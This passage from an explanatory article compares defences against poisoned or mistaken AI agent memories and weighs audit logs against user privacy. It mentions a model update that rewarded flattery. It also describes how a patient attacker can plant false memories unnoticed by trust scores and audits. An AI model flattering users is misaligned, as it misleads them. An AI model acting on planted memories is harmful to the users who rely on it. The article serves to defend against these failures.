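| Record the source of each memory update | Good for known bad sources: deletion by source was the best clean-up method in the *memorywire* test |
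| Track lineage and versions | Useful in principle, but estimates of what influenced an entry can be wrong |
| Keep snapshots for rollback | Restores the old state but loses later entries |
| Check facts before saving | Mixed: recalculation caught every shortened note in Kwon's tests, but judge models stopped few planted memories |
| Have several agents validate an entry | Mixed: consensus checks blocked many attacks but missed misleading selections of true experiences |
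| Flag unusual memory changes | Weak for clean-up: *memorywire* found provenance more useful than looking for odd content |
| Limit how long memories last | Untested alone: GitHub's memories expire after 28 days, but GitHub didn't measure the effect of expiry |

OWASP also recommends using feedback loops to correct cascading hallucinations. This works only if the feedback is accurate, and the GPT-4o update showed how a loop meant to improve a model can reward flattery. For important decisions, OWASP recommends a second check on AI-generated knowledge, but acknowledges that this will be hard to do at scale for the same reasons that people struggle to review everything an AI system does.

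### Errors that leave normal records

Audits that look for attackers can miss a mistake that many honest users share. If thousands of users give a thumbs-up to confident but wrong answers about warranties, the ratings come from real accounts at ordinary times. Taking the median rating doesn't help when most raters are wrong. To catch the mistake, a developer would have to compare the ratings with what happened later, perhaps by asking an office manager to rate a warranty letter again after the installer has replied.

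A patient attacker can also look normal for a long time. *SuperLocalMemory* simulated an agent that behaved well before it began to write contradictory memories, and its trust score eventually fell by 72%. The score falls only as evidence builds up, so the agent writes its first false memories while the system still trusts it. An attacker who planted one false claim among hundreds of true ones, and never contradicted an existing entry, might lose little trust.

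Other failures don't appear in the log. If the assistant records what it saves but not what it retrieves, an auditor can find the boiler entry but can't tell that the letter relied on it. Wu's existing audits could not have fully prevented any of the first 15 failures in that system, mostly because they didn't check for the problem.

### The cost to privacy

Better records also mean more surveillance of users. An operator may need a user's exact words to trace a false memory, and those words could include details of the user's health or family. It may also need everyone's device details and times of use to link accounts that belong to one attacker. The prompts that produced rated answers can be as private as the answers.

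Deleting these records early protects users but limits the audit. The boiler error was discovered in the third year, so a school that kept its logs for 90 days could no longer find the original conversation. OWASP recommends both logs that nobody can change and limits on how long an AI system keeps sensitive memories. These recommendations can conflict when a user asks for their data to be erased, as European law allows in many cases.

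An operator can reduce the conflict by keeping the text outside the permanent log, in a store that the user can erase. The log might contain only a code for each entry, its date and its links to other entries. After an erasure, an auditor could still find and quarantine the entries that depended on the missing text, but could no longer check whether the text had supported them. *SuperLocalMemory* instead keeps all its data on the user's own machine, with learned patterns in a separate database that can be erased. This protects the user from the operator, but prevents anyone from comparing records across users to find the same false claim planted in many memories.
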